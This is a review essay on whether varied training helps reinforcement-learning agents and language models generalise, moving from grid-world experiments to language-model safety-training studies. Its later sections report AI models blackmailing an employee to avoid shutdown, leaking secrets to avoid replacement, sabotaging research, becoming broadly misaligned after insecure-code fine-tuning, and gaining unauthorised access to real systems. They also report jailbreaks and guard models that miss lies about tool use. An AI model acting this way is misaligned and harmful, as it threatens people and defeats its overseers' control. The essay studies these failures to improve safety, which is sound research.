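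The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also includes agents from a later experiment. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

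The second stage of training did not erase the preferences learned in the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, but also came to value crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much the agent learned to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

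Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all features start at 0, and all are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 1 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 1, so training on the red cross adds only 0.5 to each feature, leaving red at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.

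| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blocking works much like gradient starvation. The full model lets features differ in strength and affect each other. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.368 for guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, so the order had a real but small effect overall.

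The table also shows why Brown and Young found that agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. The values in its three rows add up to 2, 3 and 4. Variety here broadened what the agents sought rather than leading them to a purer version of the goal, such as going only to red crosses. The second stage did not discourage the old preference, because an agent that also seeks blue diamonds loses no reward in a maze without one. Putting the old object into the second stage without a reward would reveal the old preference, since each wasted step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

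Some of the broadening may come from longer training, because only agents trained in two stages could train on more than two features. Brown and Young also used one network design and one random seed per agent, and they never trained an agent on both goals at once, which might produce different values.

### Better transfer, less new learning

An agent can also know the goal and fail because it can't work out how to achieve it. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Banyan, a grid world in which agents combine and transform objects to make a goal object. The agent gets a description of the goal object but has to learn the recipe. The researchers could vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipes separately.

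In Seth and colleagues' first experiments, agents trained on one set of tasks and then switched to another. With more variety in maps, objects or recipe structure, success fell less at the switch. Only variety in recipe structure also clearly helped agents remember the first set after training on the second. The researchers suggest this is because each structure needs its own order of steps, while the same order works on a new map or with new objects.

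Agents then received ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started every new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but their success rate hardly improved, from 0.79 at the end of the third set to 0.81 at the end of the tenth.

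Less practice at each task could explain part of this, as in Meng and colleagues' experiments with many mathematical tasks. But the agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end of training, even though they didn't practice on it again. Seth and colleagues infer that the network kept improving at what all the sets had in common but failed to learn what was specific to each new one. They suspect that the features it learned early limited what it learned later, which would fit Brown and Young's results, but they did not test this. The same pattern appeared with larger networks, transformers, and three continual-learning methods, and in a physics game called Kinetix.

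More variety therefore helped agents transfer what they had learned but, beyond a certain point, made further learning harder. A developer who trains an agent once and then freezes its weights may care only about transfer.

### Prediction as an extra objective

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer on a wider range of tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. They trained agents on 200 tasks and then fine-tuned them on each of 28 unseen tasks. Their method, MR.Q, adds objectives to the usual reward that train the network to predict its own next internal state, the next reward and whether the episode will end. They compared MR.Q with Newt, which also learns to predict but uses its predictions to plan ahead.

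Before fine-tuning, MR.Q averaged 0.13 on the unseen tasks and Newt averaged 0.09, so neither could do much without further training. After 200,000 steps of fine-tuning, they averaged 0.62 and 0.55, and MR.Q scored higher on 17 of the 28 tasks. Both methods had trained on the same 200 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that training on many tasks beats training on one.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues credit the prediction objectives with producing better representations. Their best evidence comes from single tasks, where adding these objectives to a standard method helped at all four network sizes they tried. Prediction is compatible with earning reward and uses the same experience, so the benefit seems to come from extra objectives that don't conflict. Their multitask comparison is less clear because the version of MR.Q without the prediction objectives also had no feature network. In one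 group of tasks, MR.Q's features varied along 89 main directions, compared with 21 for that version, but this compares learned features with raw inputs. That version also did as well as Newt or better, which suggests that Newt was not a very strong baseline.

### Exploring with one hard goal

Training on more goals seems to have made agents less successful in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024). The agents had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, fit a peg into a hole or get through a spiral maze. Some attempted only the final, hard goal during training, while others also attempted easier goals that people had chosen to help them. The agents with the single goal succeeded considerably more often on all four tasks.

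Agents that had practised with the single goal were also more robust in three of four tests on the lid and peg tasks. In these tests, the researchers moved the object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, either at the start of an attempt or partway through.

But the agents pursued a single goal only while collecting experience. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on many different goals, and success fell when they trained it on the hard goal alone. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes the algorithm in the same way. The result therefore doesn't favour training on one objective.

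The single goal seems to have improved exploration. Random actions never completed the lid task in 600,000 attempts, but agents aiming for the hard goal had their first success after about 3,200 attempts on average. Along the way, they flipped the lid over and pushed it away from the box. Liu and colleagues suggest that this exposed the agents to a wider range of situations, so they learned features that work in unusual ones. If so, one demanding goal can produce more varied data than a list of easier goals.

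### Agents with conflicting rewards

*On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested agents that, unlike those in the experiments above, face a lasting trade-off between rewards, such as moving fast and using little effort. These agents learn a set of policies, each balancing the rewards differently. The researchers trained them on randomly varied environments and compared their policies with an estimate of the best possible set of policies in each test environment.

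The score is the area (or volume, with more than two rewards) that the agent's policies cover on a graph of the rewards, divided by the area that the best set of policies covers. Suppose the best balanced policy gets 0.8 on each of two rewards, and the other policies in the best set get 1 on one reward and 0 on the other. The best set covers 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An agent whose only policy gets 0.4 on each reward covers 0.16 and scores 0.25, although it does half as well as the balanced policy on both rewards. With more rewards the score would be even lower, so scores from different games are hard to compare.

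Even so, the agents generalised poorly. The best of eight methods scored 0.66 in a simple moon-landing game and between 0.28 and 0.56 with three simulated robots. The best score was 0.37 in a grid with lava and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. Scores were close to zero on a Mario stage left out of training, even though its graphics resembled those of other stages.

One result seems to favour multiple rewards. Teoh and colleagues also trained an agent on a single combined reward in the same varied environments. With a hopping robot, several multi-objective methods scored higher than this agent on the combined reward in all six test environments. The best multi-objective agent leaned forward to move fast on normal ground and stayed upright on slippery ground, while the single-reward agent behaved the same way everywhere.

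But the comparison scored each multi-objective method by its best policy in each environment. The single-reward agent got the same number of attempts, but all with one policy. The advantage may come only from having several policies to choose from, as with Dai and Xiao's sets of near-optimal models. A fairer test would make the multi-objective agent choose a policy after a short trial in the new environment, then score that policy on fresh attempts.

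## Does varied safety training make language models behave well in unfamiliar situations?

Developers can find out what a language model has learned by training it on one kind of conversation and testing it in a very different one, much as a game designer can move the coin to find out what an agent has learned. In a common test of this kind, the model works as an email agent for a fictional company. It reads that the company is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee.

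In testing, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats where the model had no email or other tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction, in situations that safety training didn't cover. In a related test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Some of its good behavior apparently depended on being called Claude, which is a kind of shortcut.

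### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to those used to test it for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate the scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced average misbehaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%.

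They then improved the answers without changing how the AI behaved in them. They generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. In one of the earlier transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats analyses its goals at length and turns down sabotage in a sentence or two. In one of the new ones, an AI that could falsify performance data considers which rules this would break and looks for a proper way to object. Training on the best set of new answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%. Some of the comparisons, repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts each, gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

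Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit. Such training can therefore make a test useless for detecting misbehaviour, much of which remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

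### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A less similar data set worked better. In it, the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for an electricity grid says that staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, so the architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision should involve the people who run the grid, and suggests faster approvals and automatic responses that staff can easily reverse.

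The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were as follows. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word.)

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
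| Advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases while using one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall score on the broader audit. Training the model to give advice in a chat changed how it acted as an agent facing its own shutdown.

### Pressure within an example

How well the answers resolve the dilemmas seems to matter far more than the presence of a dilemma. Each dilemma sets a reasonable goal against a norm, but the data sets that worked badly contained the same kind of tension. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a question, revised it, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Skipping the revision of the questions made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewriting raised misbehaviour to 19%,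 almost as high as with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues did not compare training on the dilemmas with training on equally good answers to questions that involve no tension. For example, the grid architect could ask how to explain the 10% rule to new staff, and Claude could rewrite the answer just as carefully. If training on such answers worked as well, the dilemmas would be unnecessary.

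Two of their other results better support the idea that conflict in training helps. In one variant, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before highly ethical answers during training, and they report that this lowered misbehaviour by more. The other result comes from reinforcement learning on harmful requests. The basic version gave the model a short general prompt or none. The varied version kept the users' requests but added longer, more varied general prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Scores on the misbehaviour tests improved slightly but significantly faster with the varied version.

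They attribute the result to the diversity of the prompts. But some of the new prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, so the varied version also put more pressure on the model to comply. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of this added pressure.

In both cases the pressure comes from the prompt, and the right answer stays the same. A single model can learn to give that answer every time, so the training objectives are compatible. These results therefore don't support Dai and Xiao's claim about contradictory measures. The objectives would conflict if training rewarded refusal in some examples and compliance in others, with nothing to tell them apart.

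### Trick questions

Questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer put a milder kind of pressure on a model. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. A model that follows the usual link between short distances and walking will wrongly answer "walk", since the car has to get there too. They trained models on 72,000 such questions, adapted from a Chinese online forum, to test whether learning to look past the wording would also help against jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in a harmless one.

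The table shows the percentage of unsafe or questionable answers that one 7-billion-parameter model gave in each of three tests. The safety training used 5,000 ordinary requests, half harmful and half merely sensitive, and no jailbreaks.

| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 83 | 56 |
| Trick questions | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| Safety | 38 | 83 | 52 |
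| Trick questions, then safety | 25 | 73 | 46 |

On WildJailbreak, ordinary safety training made no difference, while training on trick questions cut the rate by 11 points. Combining the two made the model refuse 8.4% of harmless requests instead of 4.8%. Results for a smaller model were less consistent, as training on trick questions alone improved results on two tests but made them slightly worse on the third.

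These questions discourage a shortcut, much as a second task could stop a network from relying on the arrows in the chess book. Each has a sensible answer, so they involve no trade-off. The questions themselves may not have caused the improvement, however. The model learned from a copy of itself that had seen hints about each trick, and the comparison measures the combined effect of the questions and this method. A control that used the same method with ordinary questions would help separate the two.

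### Stories and documents

Some of the data that improved Claude's behavior contained neither tricks nor blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on invented articles, podcasts and blog posts about the constitution. A large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers are unsure whether the content of the stories matters or whether stories about any ethical, kind AI character would have the same effect.

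The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They also report that documents, carefully written chats and varied reinforcement learning each add to the benefit of the others, and conclude that diverse data is important for generalisation. The combined results are good practical evidence that one kind of data was not enough. But each addition also brought more training, and the blackmail rate kept falling as the collection of documents grew to 350 million tokens, so variety can't explain all of the improvement.

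### The same examples with different explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly why training on documents can help. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attribute preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attribute the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which express these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

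The chats fit both explanations, just as the training levels in CoinRun fit both goals, but here the documents determined which explanation the model learned, without any new examples of the right choice. The documents had less effect without the cheese chats, so the full effect required both.

Li and colleagues then applied this to a version of the email-agent test, in which the model can leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The table shows the misbehaviour rate as a percentage.

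| Model | Before | Example chats with written reasoning | Documents and example chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The training chats were single exchanges without tools, so the format of the test was new to the models, but its subject was familiar because the researchers had written the underlying specification to address self-preservation and protecting goals. That makes this a weaker test of generalisation than the one with Claude's constitution, which doesn't directly mention such scenarios. The documents also helped less with more data. Given enough chats with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without them.

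To test what the documents should contain, they also compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third added detailed sub-rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. Adding sub-rules cut this to 12%, and adding reasons cut it to 2%.

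### Narrow training with broad effects

A narrow data set can also change a model's behaviour well outside the data's subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

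It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version matters most here because the code is still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it has changed. As with the cheese chats, similar outputs led to different general behaviour depending on their explanation. This is likely because insecure code is evidence of a harmful character when it quietly endangers the user, but not when it is written for a lesson.

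Training can therefore have widespread effects even without variety. This doesn't show that good conduct spreads as easily as bad, and a single good habit can have many explanations. For example, a model that always refuses one type of request might be considerate, or it might just avoid certain words.

### Wording and order

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. More varied answers made the models safer to begin with and slowed the loss of safety in later training, whether that training used unsafe answers or ordinary harmless ones. The comparison of how quickly safety declined started from equal levels of safety, so a higher starting point doesn't explain the slower decline.

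Their theory attributes this to a force that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. In a simplified form, the pull away from safety is

p_safe Σ aᵢ² − p_unsafe Σ bᵢ²,

where p_safe and p_unsafe are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe answer, aᵢ is the probability that a safe answer continues with token i, and bᵢ is the same for unsafe answers. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and the unsafe ones vary so much that their sum is almost zero. If every safe answer starts with the same word, the first sum is 1 and the pull is 0.9. If ten first words are equally common, the sum is 0.1 and the pull is 0.09.

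The researchers couldn't measure these forces in a real model, so the experiment is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. A fixed template probably also contains less information about the particular request than a freely written answer, which could explain some of the difference. Repetitive refusals still seem to be a poor choice, since they were also associated with more false refusals in the small Llama models discussed earlier.

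The order of the data can also matter. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights on the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers, either in random order or from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was already closer to the safe one. On unfamiliar harmful prompts, the easy-to-hard method produced 13.6 percentage points fewer harmful answers than the random order. The method also updates the model's reference point between stages, so order was not the only difference. But variety can't explain the gain, because the examples were identical.

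### Guard models and new kinds of failure

The most careful test of variety used guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether it is safe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guards on ordinary harmful conversations and tested them on seven other kinds of failure. They set each guard to raise a false alarm on 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of the familiar failures. Among the new kinds, it caught 83% of answers that try to control the user, 46% of jailbreaks, under 3% of lies about the use of tools and none of the insecure code. The paper reports an average of 39%, which includes the familiar kind. The average for the seven new kinds is 31%.

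Adding another kind of failure to the training data sometimes helped guards catch the other kinds, but that could be because some kinds resemble each other. For instance, training on one set of lies about tools helps a guard catch another. To account for this, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same data. For each kind of failure, they trained six guards, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. They also trained a single guard with all six kinds added. Both methods can benefit from a similar kind of failure, but only the single guard can learn from the combination.

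The single guard did much better on hidden tool use and on scheming, in which a model notices that it is being tested and plans accordingly. The two approaches did about equally well on most of the other kinds. The researchers conclude that diversity helps in some settings but not reliably.

This comparison may slightly understate the single guard's value, because it had to keep false alarms to 1% of safe conversations, while six guards that each meet that limit could together raise them on up to 6%. However, the single guard also saw more data than any of the six, which may have helped it. Guards also only judge conversations, and a model that recognises misconduct may still engage in it.

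### Uneven safety across categories

Commercial models have had far more varied safety training than these guards, but their behaviour is still uneven. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and compared each model's scores across the categories within each test. For jailbreaks, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points out of 100. Scores on ordinary harmful requests varied much less. The researchers compare current safety training to overfitting.

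The gap alone doesn't establish that. Some jailbreaks are harder to resist than others, so even a model with a general understanding of harm would score unevenly. The study also examines finished models without varying their training. It does show that a model with a high average score can still have serious weaknesses.

Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Scores for resisting jailbreaks and for answering harmless requests had a correlation of −0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. A model can still do well on both, as GPT-5 did with scores of 90 and 88, respectively.

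### How unfamiliar are the tests?

The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares safety tests to teaching a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is only slightly out-of-distribution. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further out. According to the post, most evaluations are like the first fork, while safely running the world would be like the second for a model trained as a chatbot.

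By that standard, the advice experiment lies somewhere in between. The model went from advising others to acting for itself, but both settings involve an ethical choice that the text makes fairly obvious. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report transfer between more similar situations. They had AI agents develop training methods for one failure at a time, such as deception, using several benchmarks for each. The best methods also worked on a benchmark left out of the search, in longer audits and on larger models. Because the benchmarks for each failure measure the same goal, this is evidence for varying the measurements but little evidence about varying the goals.

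Results from real use have been less encouraging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames its own security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The blackmail tests measure something close to that willingness to do harm. According to Kutasov and colleagues, by May 2026 every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 had received their improved training. That probably includes Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents. The incidents show that near-perfect scores on fictional dilemmas don't guarantee good behaviour in real use. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how a model without it would have acted.

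Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He bases this judgement on experience rather than a controlled experiment, but his team has unusual access to the models. His view fits the finding that training Claude on test-like cases improved its scores on similar tests but not on the broader audit.

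### From behaviour to representations

The results for Claude are about behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms. One finding suggests that the change inside the model is incomplete. After training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. A model with one set of values that applied to itself should answer both the same way.

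Training can also leave effects that don't show in a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues retrained models with emergent misalignment on harmless answers, which removed most of the misbehaviour within a few steps. When they brought back the harmful data, the misbehaviour returned faster in models whose original harmful training had lasted longer, even though the models had started this stage with similar scores. The researchers infer from the speed of relearning that something survived in the weights that the scores didn't reveal, but they did not look for it in the activations.

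Existing studies of activations address related questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the effects of narrow, harmful data to features that represent a kind of character. That would explain why training a model on insecure code changes its behaviour in unrelated conversations. Stories about good behaviour might work through similar features, but the Claude experiments don't test this.

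Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, while insecure code and lies about tools lay far from it. The guard seems to have learned one general direction for harm that covers only some new failures. This guard had the original, restricted training, so the plot doesn't show whether more varied data would bring insecure code and lies about tools onto the line. Repeating the plot for the guard trained on six extra kinds of failure would be a simple way to find out.

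Deniz and colleagues compared activations before and after further training other than safety training. When developers trained a Llama model to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it became much less resistant to altered inputs. On 50 such inputs, the cosine between its last-layer activations and those of the original model averaged 0.09. Another training method preserved much more of this resistance, and the cosine was 0.83. These results link the loss of robustness to changed representations, but a rotation that loses no information can also produce a low cosine.

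Examining models' internal representations is also becoming more important for practical reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone could read the ethical reasoning that made the advice data so effective, but future models may make decisions without writing out any reasoning.
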